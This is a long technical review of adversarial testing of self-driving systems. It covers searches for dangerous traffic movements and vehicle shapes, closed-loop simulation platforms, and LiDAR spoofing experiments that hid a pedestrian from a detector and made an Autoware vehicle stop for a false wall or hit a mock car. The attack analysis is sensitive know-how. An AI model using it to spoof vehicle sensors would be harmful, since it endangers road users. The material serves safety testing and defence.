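The alternative is to sort the collisions one by one. Sadat and colleagues did this for PLT's planner in their 2019 paper. On a set of difficult recordings, 0.826% of the planner's plans overlapped an obstacle within three seconds. The figure fell to 0.340% when they left out obstacles that the system had missed or had forecast to stay clear. More than half of the overlaps therefore involved a detection or forecasting error, or a vehicle far enough behind to react. Wang and colleagues report no such breakdown.

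Researchers disagree about how well detection scores predict driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detectors that fed the same planner in a closed-loop simulator, and found that the usual detection scores closely tracked how well the car drove. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for and found detection errors that score well but still make a planner fail. These results are compatible because a better detector usually improves driving on average, while an adversarial search looks for cases where a good detection score doesn't lead to good driving.

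*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes estimating how much effort a planner would need to avoid a collision after each detection error. Researchers could use these estimates to identify which errors in AdvSim's scenes made a collision harder to avoid.

### Collisions with actors that nobody altered

In several of the published examples, the tested car hits an actor that the search did not alter. IL avoids an altered vehicle that is changing lanes at speed behind it, then hits the vehicle in front. PLT hits a vehicle and two hidden pedestrians at a crossroads. P3 hits a pedestrian on a crossing.

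These crashes happen in at least two ways. The altered vehicle can push the tested car towards someone else, as it did with IL. It can also block the LiDAR's view of a pedestrian, so PLT doesn't detect the pedestrian and its planner doesn't stop.

P3 was supposed to handle hidden actors better, and some evidence suggests that it does. Sadat and colleagues ran closed-loop tests with 80 scenes in which one or two vehicles emerged from behind something and failed to give way. P3 crashed 9.8% of the time, compared with 18.5% for a version with ordinary detections and forecasts. But the layers for hidden actors were only one of the differences between the two versions, and AdvSim still produced a scenario in which P3 hit a pedestrian.

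Some of these collisions might not happen on a real road, because the unaltered actors can't react either. In one scene, P3 changes lanes to avoid a reversing bus and is hit by the vehicle behind. A human driver in that vehicle would have had a chance to brake. Wang and colleagues don't report how many collisions involved unaltered actors, or how many of those were rear-end collisions.

### A hard scene for one system can be easy for another

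Wang and colleagues ran each system on the scenes AdvSim had found against the others to see whether the systems share weaknesses. Each row of this table gives one system's collision rate within five seconds, first in the original scenes and then in the scenes found against each system. Bold marks each system's rate in the scenes found against it.

| System driving | Original scenes | Found against IL | Found against NMP | Found against PLT | Found against P3 |
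|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 20.4% | **25.2%** | 24.9% | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 17.1% | **42.2%** | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 9.5% | 14.5% | **31.6%** | 22.2% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 6.8% | 14.0% | 13.1% | **32.0%** |

Every system except IL did much worse in the scenes designed for it than in those designed for the others. NMP crashed in 42.2% of its own scenes, but in no more than 24.2% of any other system's. P3's scenes transferred best, raising the other three systems' collision rates by an average of 8.6 percentage points, compared with about 4 for NMP's and PLT's scenes. Wang and colleagues link this to P3's robustness, which makes sense, since a movement that causes the most robust system to fail may well do the same to the others. With only four systems, though, it could also be a coincidence.

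PLT and P3 were slightly safer in the scenes found against IL than in the original traffic, colliding in about 11 and 7 fewer scenes. The original scenes were already tight, because Wang and colleagues had picked them for that reason, and moving a vehicle to trouble IL can take it out of the way of a system that plans a different path. The result also eases one worry about the simulated LiDAR data, because if edited point clouds were enough to confuse PLT and P3, their collision rates should have gone up in these scenes. The search could still have exploited rarer flaws in the simulator.

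In P3's scenes, PLT's collision rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2%, yet its plans ended on average only 13 cm further from the human path than in the original scenes. In many of these transferred collisions, PLT probably planned much the same path as before and the altered vehicle drove into it. If PLT had swerved into the collisions, the average distance would likely have grown more.

Ranking the systems by their collision rates in the scenes found against each of them would put IL first, which is absurd. Comparing two systems on scenes found against a third is fairer, and it gives nearly the same order as the original traffic, with P3 best, then PLT, then NMP and IL. It also weakens the claim that PLT's hand-written costs made it more robust than NMP, because in the scenes found against P3, NMP's collision rate rose by 9.7 percentage points and PLT's by 10.1. This comparison is still imperfect,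 because PLT's detector uses the same network design as P3's and the two may share some weaknesses.

Later work has mostly used cameras. *Challenger* (2025) generates adversarial driving videos, and all four of the newer end-to-end systems tested on them had substantially more collisions within three seconds. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), training the DiffusionDrive planner on scenes aimed at it roughly halved its closed-loop collisions, while adversarial scenes aimed at no particular planner didn't help. This result fits the pattern in the transfer table, although the two sets of scenes also differed in the driving the planner learned to copy.

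By contrast, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trained an adversary against one planner and found that it remained effective against others without retraining. Its main score measures who was responsible, not how often the car crashed, so it can't be compared directly with AdvSim's figures. The adversary is a learned policy that can respond to what happens in the scene, whereas a vehicle in AdvSim follows a fixed path chosen for one system. This difference might explain why the learned adversary transfers better.

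### Altering up to five vehicles

Wang and colleagues also let AdvSim alter several vehicles at once, with P3 as the tested system.

| Vehicles altered | Collisions within 5 s | Distance from human path at 5 s | Lateral acceleration | Occupancy forecast at 5 s (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 4.74 m | 3.09 m/s² | 48.6% |
| 1 | 32.0% | 6.63 m | 3.18 m/s² | 45.9% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 7.21 m | 3.28 m/s² | 42.1% |
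| 3 | 30.6% | 7.10 m | 3.38 m/s² | 39.2% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 7.36 m | 3.73 m/s² | 33.5% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 7.86 m | 4.62 m/s² | 30.5% |

Letting the search control a second vehicle raised the number of scenes with collisions by six at most, and the collision rate fell when it controlled more. The rate probably fell because the search failed to find the worst scenes. With five vehicles, it could leave four close to their recorded paths, so the worst scene available should be about as bad as with one vehicle, or worse. But if one vehicle takes 14 numbers to describe, five take 70, and Wang and colleagues add that it becomes harder to find plausible movements for all of them together.

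P3's forecasts kept getting worse as its collision rate fell. With five altered vehicles, its F1 score was 15 points lower than with one, but it had about 21 fewer collisions. This is the clearest sign in the AdvSim results that a system's average forecasting score poorly predicts whether it will crash.

### Why 8.5% is not a crash rate

P3, the best of the four systems, still collided in 8.5% of the unaltered scenes, or about 35 of 409. Those scenes come from less than three hours of driving, so that many collisions would amount to about 12 crashes an hour.

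Much of this comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the scenes. In the P3 paper, Sadat and colleagues tested the same four types of system on a broader set of recordings, also with five-second plans. IL collided in 12.3% of cases, NMP in 5.2%, PLT in 2.9% and P3 in 1.8%. The comparison is rough because the data and training differ, but P3's rate was nearly five times as high in the AdvSim scenes.

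The rest comes largely from making the car follow one plan for five seconds, when a real car would replan many times. In the original scenes, P3's collision rate rose from 0.8% at three seconds to 8.5% at five, so about nine in ten of its collisions happened in the last two seconds.

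## What changes when the tested car can react?

In AdvSim's open-loop test, a driving system makes a single five-second plan after one second of LiDAR data, so it can't correct the plan when the altered vehicle does something new. The other actors don't brake or steer in response when the tested car comes near.

The driving systems in *ADV3D* work more like those on the road. They replan every tenth of a second, so the car drives only the first 2% of a five-second plan before replacing it. An open-loop test scores the whole plan, including the part the car would have replaced.

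### Invented and hidden failures

Suppose the tested car is travelling at 15 m/s and a van in the next lane is 12 m ahead, travelling at 12 m/s. The van stays in its lane during the one second of LiDAR data, and the driving system plans to keep the car at the same speed. The van then moves into the car's lane. AdvSim's checks allow this movement because the human driver slowed down in the recording. The car closes the gap at 3 m/s and hits the van after four seconds, so the open-loop test counts a collision.

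In a closed-loop test, new sweeps show the van drifting across. If the system notices after two seconds and takes another half second to respond, the gap is 4.5 m and the braking it needs is:

3² / (2 × 4.5) = 1 m/s²

Passengers would hardly notice braking that gentle. This failure is an artifact of the open-loop test. Such a test can also produce a false failure when the other driver would have braked, as in the scene where P3 changes lanes and a vehicle hits it from behind.

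An open-loop test can also hide failures. Suppose a car moving at 20 m/s is 100 m from a stopped truck. The truck returns few LiDAR points, and the system wrongly predicts that the truck is about to pull away. The system plans to hold its speed for one second and then brake at 3 m/s², which takes 20 + 67 = 87 m. This plan would stop the car in time, so an open-loop test passes it.

In a closed loop, the car follows that plan for a tenth of a second and then makes a new one. If the same wrong forecast returns each time, the car keeps delaying braking, and no single plan looks dangerous until it is nearly too late to stop. After three seconds, the car is 40 m from the truck and needs to brake at 5 m/s². After four seconds, it needs 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

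### A vehicle's shape in five numbers

*ADV3D* changes the shape of the closest vehicle ahead of the tested vehicle (a truck in these experiments) and leaves every vehicle's path alone. To get shapes that could pass for real vehicles, it builds its search space from computer models of sedans, sports cars, SUVs, vans and pickups.

They first convert each model into a signed distance field, a 100 × 100 × 100 grid that stores each position's distance to the vehicle's surface. The distance is negative inside the vehicle and zero on its surface.

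In this format, averaging two vehicles gives a sensible blend. Say a sedan's roof is 1.4 m high and a van's is 2 m. At a height of 1.7 m above the middle of the floor, the sedan's grid stores about +0.3 and the van's about −0.3. The average is zero, so the blended vehicle has a roof at 1.7 m. Averaging two surface meshes wouldn't work, because their corner points differ in number and position.

A million values per vehicle are far too many to search over. Principal component analysis finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation between the models:

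z = Wᵀ(Φ − μ), Φ′ = Wz + μ

Here Φ is one vehicle's list of distances, μ is the average over all vehicles, and W holds the main patterns. The code z measures how much of each pattern the vehicle has, and the second formula uses z to rebuild an approximate distance field Φ′. The marching cubes algorithm then goes through the grid cell by cell and places small triangles where the distance changes sign. These triangles form a mesh that simulated laser pulses can hit.

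The researchers kept only three patterns because additional ones captured finer detail that was mostly quirks of individual models, and made the blended shapes look less realistic. Two more numbers scale the vehicle's length and width, each by a factor between 0.8 and 1.3. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide could become 3.6 to 5.85 m long and 1.44 to 2.34 m wide.

Each of the three pattern numbers has to stay between the lowest and highest values found among the original models, but the search can still combine one number typical of a van with another typical of a sports car, even if no vehicle has both. One published result is an unusually short and wide truck, and the researchers report that the search sometimes produced artefacts or oblong wheels.

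Changing a vehicle's shape can also hide other vehicles. A 1.8 m wide car 20 m from the LiDAR casts a shadow 3.6 m wide at 40 m. Widening the car by the maximum factor of 1.3 increases the shadow to 4.7 m. Several of the published examples show detection failures caused by this occlusion.

### The loss and the search

At each moment, the program gives the driving system's output a cost with three parts:

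C = l_det + λ_pred l_pred + λ_plan c_plan

The detection part rises when the system becomes less sure of real vehicles or more sure of false ones:

l_det = −α Σ IoU × confidence + β Σ (1 − IoU) × confidence

The first sum covers correct boxes and the second covers false ones, with α and β as weights. Suppose the system detects a car with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, which contributes −0.72α. If a new shape lowers the overlap to 0.6 and the confidence to 0.5, the contribution becomes −0.30α, so the cost rises by 0.42α.

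The prediction part, l_pred, is the mean displacement error over the system's alternative forecasts. The planning part, c_plan, is the sum of the plan's jerk and lateral acceleration. For the first of the two driving systems, λ_pred is 0.1 and λ_plan is 0.5. The detection and prediction parts cover every actor in the area around the tested vehicle, because altering one actor's shape can affect how the system perceives the others. The program searches for the shape that gives the highest total cost over the whole run.

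The search objective has no collision term. The researchers explain that a simple one would be zero in most runs, giving the search little guidance, and that collisions are hard to produce on a highway if every other vehicle keeps its recorded path. They also didn't use collisions to measure the results.

The search again uses Bayesian optimisation, with 100 trials per scene, the first 11 of which provide initial data. It explores less than AdvSim's search because it multiplies the uncertainty by 1 instead of 3. In the earlier example, where the first trial had a loss of 1, AdvSim next tried an entirely different perturbation. With a multiplier of 1, the similar perturbation has a bound of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and the different one has a bound of 1, so this search would stay close to the first trial.

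Its statistical model also assumes that the loss can change sharply between similar shapes. Shifting one of the five numbers by a tenth of its range lowers the assumed correlation to 0.48, and shifting all five by that much lowers it to 0.03. Each trial therefore provides information about only a small part of the space.

### Shapes found with and without a reacting car

The main experiment uses 100 highway recordings of 20 seconds each, though the reported measures cover five seconds of driving. The first driving system detects vehicles as boxes and forecasts their paths. The second predicts which patches of space are occupied and which way each is moving. Both use the planner from PLT, one of the systems in AdvSim's tests. The simulator assumes the vehicle follows each plan perfectly.

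The researchers ran the search for the worst shapes twice. In the closed-loop search, the driving system controlled the tested vehicle in every trial. In the open-loop search, the vehicle stayed on its recorded path. They then tested both sets of shapes in closed loop. These are the results for the first system, with acceleration and jerk measured on the path the vehicle actually drove.

| Shapes | Detection AP | Mean forecast error | Lateral acceleration | Jerk |
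|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 4.90 m | 0.194 m/s² | 0.331 m/s³ |
| Found in open loop | 88.3% | 4.87 m | 0.207 m/s² | 0.337 m/s³ |
| Found in closed loop | 80.1% | 5.09 m | 0.265 m/s² | 0.401 m/s³ |

The shapes from the open-loop search made almost no difference. Those from the closed-loop search lowered the detector's precision by eight points and raised lateral acceleration by 37% and jerk by 21%.

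These are perception and comfort results, so they can't be compared with AdvSim's collision rates. The average levels are also low. A lateral acceleration of 0.265 m/s² is about an eighth of that of a car taking a bend of 200 m radius at 20 m/s. But averages can hide a few harsh manoeuvres. If the whole rise in jerk came from five of the 100 scenes, jerk in those five would have risen by 1.4 m/s³. In one published example, a tiny city car ahead led the system to misjudge a vehicle behind, and the truck braked hard.

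The comparison favours the closed-loop search because that search tried 100 shapes in closed loop and kept the most harmful, while each open-loop shape got a single closed-loop run. Even 100 random shapes might have included one more harmful than the open-loop choice. The published tables also don't give the objective values of the open-loop shapes on the recorded path. Those shapes may have caused failures there that disappeared once the vehicle could react, or they may never have caused many.

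*ADV3D* concludes that open-loop attacks do not generalise well to a vehicle that reacts. The second system's results only partly support this. Its occupancy precision rose from 83.1% to 85.7% with the open-loop shapes and fell to 78.8% with the closed-loop ones, which fits the conclusion. But jerk rose nearly as much with the open-loop shapes (from 0.315 to 0.424 m/s³) as with the closed-loop ones (to 0.431), even though the system located vehicles slightly better with the open-loop shapes than before. Lateral acceleration rose from 0.263 to 0.279 m/s² with the open-loop shapes, only about a third of the rise with the closed-loop ones (to 0.308).

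A smaller test on one scene also gave mixed results. A traffic model controlled the other vehicles, so they could react too. Detection precision fell from 98.7% to 59.3% with the open-loop shape and to 52.1% with the closed-loop one. The open-loop shape therefore caused most of the precision loss that the closed-loop shape did. But it reduced the error of the system's best forecast from 5.91 to 5.23 m, while the closed-loop shape raised it to 6.86 m.

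### A hard-to-detect shape may barely affect the driving

The researchers also ran closed-loop searches that targeted one or two parts of the driving system instead of all three. They used the first system on ten of the recordings. In each recording, they altered the three closest vehicles ahead one at a time, with 100 trials per vehicle, and reported the worst result.

| Target of the search | Detection AP | Mean forecast error | Lateral acceleration | Jerk |
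|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original shapes) | 88.7% | 4.99 m | 0.261 m/s² | 0.294 m/s³ |
| Detection | 69.6% | 5.02 m | 0.239 m/s² | 0.310 m/s³ |
| Forecasts | 83.1% | 6.34 m | 0.254 m/s² | 0.412 m/s³ |
| Comfort | 86.7% | 6.03 m | 0.324 m/s² | 0.434 m/s³ |
| Detection and forecasts | 70.1% | 5.98 m | 0.223 m/s² | 0.401 m/s³ |
| Detection and comfort | 72.3% | 6.04 m | 0.342 m/s² | 0.401 m/s³ |
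| All three | 75.4% | 6.21 m | 0.411 m/s² | 0.410 m/s³ |

The search that targeted detection lowered the detector's precision by 19 points, the largest drop in the table, but jerk rose by only 5% and lateral acceleration fell. The search that targeted comfort raised jerk by 48% and lowered precision by just two points. A tester who chose shapes by detection score alone would have picked ones that hardly changed the driving.

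This is good evidence for testing the whole system, although it comes from only ten scenes. It doesn't show that a missed vehicle is harmless, because a truck that fails to detect a vehicle may drive smoothly until it crashes, and neither jerk nor lateral acceleration would reflect the danger.

In the table, forecasts and comfort clearly affect each other. Shapes that worsened the forecasts also raised jerk by 40%, and shapes that worsened comfort added about a metre to the mean forecast error. The researchers say that each single-target search produced shapes that were risky only for its own target, but the table supports that only for detection. The link between forecasts and comfort makes sense for a planner that scores paths by their overlap with forecast movements, because the plan jumps when a forecast jumps from one sweep to the next.

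Targeting all three parts gave the highest lateral acceleration but not the worst value on any other measure. It is a compromise, useful to a tester who doesn't yet know which part is weak.

Altering more vehicles at once made things steadily worse. On the same ten recordings, jerk rose to 0.405 m/s³ with one altered vehicle, 0.475 with three and 0.535 with five, and detection precision fell to 76.5%, 70.2% and 64.5%. In AdvSim, collisions became rarer when the search controlled three or more vehicles. New movements have to avoid one another, while new shapes mostly don't interfere. Detection precision also counts every vehicle, so each altered one adds to the loss. (This comparison gives the original precision as 92.7%, while the table of search targets gives 88.7% for the same recordings. The forecast and comfort figures match, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

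### Freely deformed meshes and ordinary vehicles

Earlier attacks, including the rooftop objects of Tu and colleagues, moved the corner points of a mesh directly. To compare this approach with the five-number code, the researchers used one scene in which their method had worked especially well. They gave the altered vehicle a mesh with 252 corner points, so the search covered 756 coordinates, and limited how far each coordinate could move.

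The Jensen–Shannon divergence measured realism by comparing the shape's outline from above with the outlines of the vehicle models. A perfect match scores 0.

| Shape | Detection AP | Jerk | Divergence from real outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.090 m/s³ | – |
| Corner points moved up to 0.2 m | 98.7% | 0.090 m/s³ | 0.285 |
| Corner points moved up to 0.5 m | 80.2% | 0.090 m/s³ | 0.688 |
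| Corner points moved up to 1 m | 46.6% | 0.163 m/s³ | 0.796 |
| Five-number code | 50.3% | 0.111 m/s³ | 0.175 |

The free mesh had to move by up to a metre to do as much damage as the code, and by then it no longer resembled a vehicle. A coarser mesh with 100 triangles gave similar results. The failure of the smaller deformations doesn't prove that they are harmless. The researchers suspect that a black-box search can't optimize so many numbers at once. With access to the detector's gradients, a tester might find a dangerous deformation of 20 cm.

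In a more revealing comparison, apparently on the same scene, the researchers tried all 746 vehicles in their library instead of generating new shapes.

| Search method | Runs | GPU hours | Detection AP | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 19.6 | 50.3% | 0.111 m/s³ |
| Blend search (mixes local and global search) | 100 | 19.6 | 52.4% | 0.090 m/s³ |
| Grid with three values per number | 243 | 47.8 | 52.7% | 0.090 m/s³ |
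| Random search | 500 | 98.3 | 52.4% | 0.090 m/s³ |
| Every vehicle in the library | 746 | 146.6 | 52.7% | 0.090 m/s³ |

In this scene, a vehicle from the library lowered detection precision almost as much as the best generated shape. This makes the weakness more worrying, since a model of an existing vehicle can trigger it, but it also makes the search seem less essential. The search's main benefit here was speed, because it needed about a seventh as many runs. It was also the only method that changed jerk.

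The five methods' results were within 2.4 points of one another, so the detector must be vulnerable to many shapes in this scene. The scene is not typical, since precision fell by 48 points here, compared with an average of eight across the 100 recordings.

### The cost of letting the car react

A closed-loop search of 100 trials took 19.6 GPU hours, or about 12 minutes per trial. Wang and colleagues reported that AdvSim's open-loop search of 75 trials took 0.06 GPU hours. The closed-loop search used more than 300 times as much GPU time, though the hardware, simulators and driving systems were different.

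Much of the difference in computing time comes from replanning. In five seconds of closed-loop driving at ten plans a second, the driving system runs 50 times, while AdvSim runs it once. The simulator must also generate every sweep in full. If all 100 scenes took as much GPU time as the one in the table, the main closed-loop experiment took about 1,960 GPU hours, or 82 days on a single GPU. AdvSim could search 409 scenes in about a day.

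Searching in open loop and then confirming the worst cases in closed loop takes less computation than searching in closed loop throughout. This would remove failures that occur only in open loop, but it would miss those that occur only in closed loop, because the first stage would have discarded them. For the first system in *ADV3D*, it would have found almost no failures.

### Closed-loop platforms of 2025 and 2026

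Some newer platforms do search over movement in closed loop, but with cameras. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end systems that plan from camera images. Each test has two runs. In the first, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the tested car drives itself. A forecasting model then proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles, and the program scores each path:

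score = p × c^w × e^(−uJ), where c = γ^(t − 1)

Here p is the path's probability under the forecasting model, t is the time step at which the path would first hit the tested car, and J is the path's jerk. The weights w and u and the decay factor γ set the balance between these terms. With γ = 0.9, a collision at the first step gives c = 1 and one at the tenth gives 0.39, so earlier collisions score higher. In the second run, the vehicle drives the highest-scoring path, and an image generator produces the tested car's camera views.

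On more than 500 recordings, UniAD's completion rate fell from 86.7% to 39.8%, and VAD's fell from 80.6% to 40.8%. The program chose each path by assuming the tested car would drive as it had in the first run. This nearly open-loop choice still worked when the car could react. Open-loop searches may therefore transfer better for movement than for shape, perhaps because a car can't always escape a vehicle that drives into its path. The score includes no check that escape was possible, so some of these crashes may have been unavoidable.

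Image quality is another concern. UniAD's detection score was 37.9 on real images and 18.5 on generated ones, so it detected far less than it would on a real road. Geng and colleagues attribute the crash in their example to the other vehicle's behaviour rather than to the images. The runs without an adversary also used generated images, which partly supports this explanation. But a car with poor detection may manage ordinary traffic and still fail when another vehicle cuts in.

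*DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster camera simulator built from Gaussians, which produces 45 frames per second in closed-loop tests. Its background vehicles respond to the tested car using standard rules for following distance and lane changes. The tester picks one of four difficulty levels, with no search for scenarios. Each level changes the traffic density, the lighting and the aggressiveness of other drivers together, so the results can't show which of these caused the failures. UniAD's success rate fell from 85% at the easiest level to 31% at the hardest, and VAD's fell from 81.5% to 22%. Li and colleagues leave LiDAR for future work.

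Two platforms built on the CARLA simulator combine traffic with attacks on sensor data. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose a threatening vehicle and its behaviour, then adds background vehicles that make a collision more likely. It can also alter sensor data, put misleading patterns on objects and connect to physical cars. As described, it is the broadest of the group, but the short paper presenting it reports no test results and doesn't specify whether any of the tested systems used LiDAR.

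*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that moves, adds or removes points in simulated LiDAR sweeps. It can also falsify GPS positions and the radio messages that vehicles exchange. A configuration file sets the traffic, so the program doesn't search for dangerous movements. The program can pass its data to a complete driving system, but the demonstration measures the effect of the attacks on a detector.

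| Work | Sensors of the tested system | Movement of other vehicles | Sensor data | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LiDAR | Searched | Edited to match the movement | Open loop |
| *ADV3D* | LiDAR | As recorded | Changed through the vehicle's shape, which is searched | Closed loop |
| Geng and colleagues | Cameras | Chosen from 32 paths | Generated to match the movement | Closed loop |
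| Li and colleagues | Cameras | Set by difficulty level | Generated to match, with varied lighting | Closed loop |
| Liu and colleagues | Not specified | Proposed by a language model | Attacked directly or through patterns on objects | Closed loop, no results |
| Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | LiDAR | Set by a configuration file | Points moved, added or removed | Detector only |

None of these six methods searches over movement with LiDAR in closed loop on hundreds of scenes. Such a method may exist elsewhere, published or inside a company. Closed-loop searches over movement, including KING, existed before 2023, but *ADV3D* describes them as limited to a few hand-made scenes in CARLA. *ADV3D* names its lack of a movement search as its main limitation.

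Computing time is one obstacle. At 12 minutes per trial, AdvSim's 75 trials on each of 409 scenes would take about 6,000 GPU hours. That figure should fall, because the newest LiDAR simulators can generate scans as fast as a real sensor.

Keeping the scenarios fair is a harder problem. AdvSim guarantees that the tested car could have avoided a crash by following the human driver's recorded path, but only because every other actor follows a fixed path. Once other drivers respond to the tested car, the traffic no longer matches the recording, and the human's path may not be safe. A closed-loop search would need another way to check that the car could have avoided a crash, such as running a second planner that is given every actor's true position.

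## Can a deliberate attack on the LiDAR change how the car drives?

In *AdvSim* and *ADV3D*, the traffic causes the failure and the LiDAR works correctly. An attacker can instead spoof the LiDAR, adding false points or removing real ones. Researchers have done both to a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. At speeds of no more than 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and drove into a mock car it should have detected. In a test at 60 km/h, the same researchers showed that an attack can hide a pedestrian from a detector, but a human was driving.

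### From Apollo's detector to a car at 60 km/h

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues replayed false points to a LiDAR, but this alone did not make the detector in Baidu's Apollo report a false object. In later attacks, researchers arranged the points to suit the detector. Zhang and colleagues note that a few well-chosen points can then pass for an object. They add that researchers worked out some of these arrangements in simulation, and that nobody knows how reliably an attacker could reproduce them on a real sensor.

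In eight earlier studies that tested attacks on real sensors, the fastest target moved at 5 km/h and the longest attack distance was 15 m. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues raised these figures to 60 km/h and 110 m in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*.

In the researchers' main test, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane on a private road. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, with the attack removing LiDAR points from the pedestrian, and measured how often a detector missed the pedestrian. One of the LiDARs, the Hesai AT128, uses pulse fingerprinting, which marks its own pulses so that it can reject light from other sources. The table gives the percentage of detections missed at 60 km/h. The figures in the columns without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates.

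| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

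The paper's main result, a success rate of at least 96% down to 20 m, applies to the Livox Horizon. With the AT128, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time between 10 and 40 m even without an attack. If "success" means a missed detection, the attack made no difference between 20 and 30 m. Within 10 m, the detector missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without it, so something other than the attack must explain part of the close-range results. The two LiDARs also fed different detectors, so it is hard to attribute the difference in their results to fingerprinting.

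Higher speed did not weaken the attack on either sensor. The detector could still find the pedestrian unless the attack removed about 95% of the points.

Sato and colleagues chose 20 m because it is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. If the car took half a second to react, it would travel 8.3 m before it began to brake. If a pedestrian in its path became visible only at 20 m, the car would then hit them at about 39 km/h.

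Adding points at speed was harder to sustain. Sato and colleagues created a false wall at a fixed position on the road by attacking an older LiDAR whose firing pattern was predictable. At 60 km/h, the sensor recorded an average of about 1,000 false points when the wall was 20 to 30 m away, but only 410 when it was within 10 m. A real wall would have gained points as the car approached, so the false one became less convincing. Sato and colleagues report no detector results for this test.

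### When Autoware was driving

Sato and colleagues then let Autoware drive a small research vehicle with the same older LiDAR. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car. When the attack removed the mock car's points, the vehicle drove into the mock car at about 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

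These tests show most directly that an attack on the sensor can change the driving, because the whole driving system was running in closed loop. But Sato and colleagues don't report how many runs they did, so the tests show that the outcome is possible but not how often it would happen. Autoware also detected obstacles by grouping nearby points, a simpler method than the neural detectors in newer systems.

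Sato and colleagues did not test software control and high speed together. They consider crashes at higher speeds very likely to be feasible, which is plausible for a car that relies on a single LiDAR. In their high-speed test, the attack hid the pedestrian for most of the approach, so a tracker would have had few earlier detections to fill the gap. A car with cameras and radar might still have detected the pedestrian.

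### How a false vehicle can lead to braking

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew each attack as an error propagation graph, a diagram of the steps between interference with a sensor and a physical consequence. The nodes are attacks, errors inside the driving system, and outcomes such as hard braking or a collision. Each arrow between nodes applies only under a stated condition. Several errors can feed one arrow, as when the system combines camera and LiDAR detections into a single result.

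Each error also has coarse ratings for precision (how closely the attacker controls it), continuity (how consistently it recurs from frame to frame), and intensity (its size). Other ratings record its distance from the tested car and whether it changes over time. In theory, an attack fails if any rating falls short of what the next arrow requires.

Their worked example is a false vehicle made of spoofed LiDAR points. It can cause braking by two routes.

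| Stage | False vehicle close ahead | Moving false vehicle further away |
|---|---|---|
| Point cloud | Needs a dense group of false points, which is difficult within 5 m | Needs fewer points, but over many sweeps |
| Detector | Reports a vehicle | Reports a vehicle in most sweeps |
| Sensor fusion | LiDAR detection must outweigh the camera | LiDAR detection must outweigh the camera |
| Tracking | Not needed | Joins the detections into one continuous track |
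| Prediction | Not needed | Extends the track into the tested car's path |
| Planner | Brakes for the vehicle | Brakes for the forecast conflict |

Suppose the tested car is moving at 10 m/s and a false vehicle appears in the next lane, 20 m ahead. The false vehicle seems to move forward at 5 m/s while drifting towards the car's lane at 1.2 m/s. After three seconds, the forecast has it drifting 3.6 m sideways into the tested car's lane, only 5 m ahead. The attacker doesn't have to create a dense object at 5 m, because the forecast already places the distant one there.

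With tracking, an attack can work even if the false vehicle is missing from some sweeps. If the vehicle has an independent 70% chance of appearing in each sweep, it has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of appearing in ten in a row. But once a tracker has started a track, if it can keep the track through two missed sweeps in a row, it would hold it for all ten about 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat tracking as raising an error's continuity from medium to high, the level that prediction requires.

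Zhang and colleagues consider the longer route more feasible than creating a close object, but it is so far untested. Sato and colleagues took the direct route by creating a false wall, using an old sensor at low speed. The graphs are also qualitative, and two experts drew each one by hand. Fifteen outside researchers checked a graph for a paper they knew well. At least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every measure, but only 53% approved of how it handled uncertainty.

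Zhang and colleagues tested three other attacks, using nuScenes recordings and a chain of existing research models for detection, tracking and prediction. In one, they switched an object's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated it as a new object and discarded its history, so the system had no forecast for a vehicle it could still detect. In another, they delayed the LiDAR data by a second, and the combined camera and LiDAR detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. The third altered the car's estimated position. None of the tests included a planner, so they don't show whether a car would have braked or crashed.

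### What stands in the attacker's way

Sensor fusion is the least tested barrier to these attacks. A camera may still see a pedestrian who is missing from the point cloud. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on detection or localisation, and only 4 had been tested against a system that combines sensors. The other 55 may work less well, or not at all, on a car that also has cameras and radar.

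An attacker also needs to control the error, which is difficult without knowing the car's exact sensors and software. Many studies avoid this problem by giving the attacker full access to the model under attack. Rain, fog, sensor noise and passing traffic also make the actual error differ from the intended one.

The attack must also last, because a tracker can tolerate an occasional missed detection. A person has to go undetected in sweep after sweep before the planner stops accounting for them. In an earlier attack on forecasting, some of the same researchers found that an error was much harder to sustain over six frames than over one.

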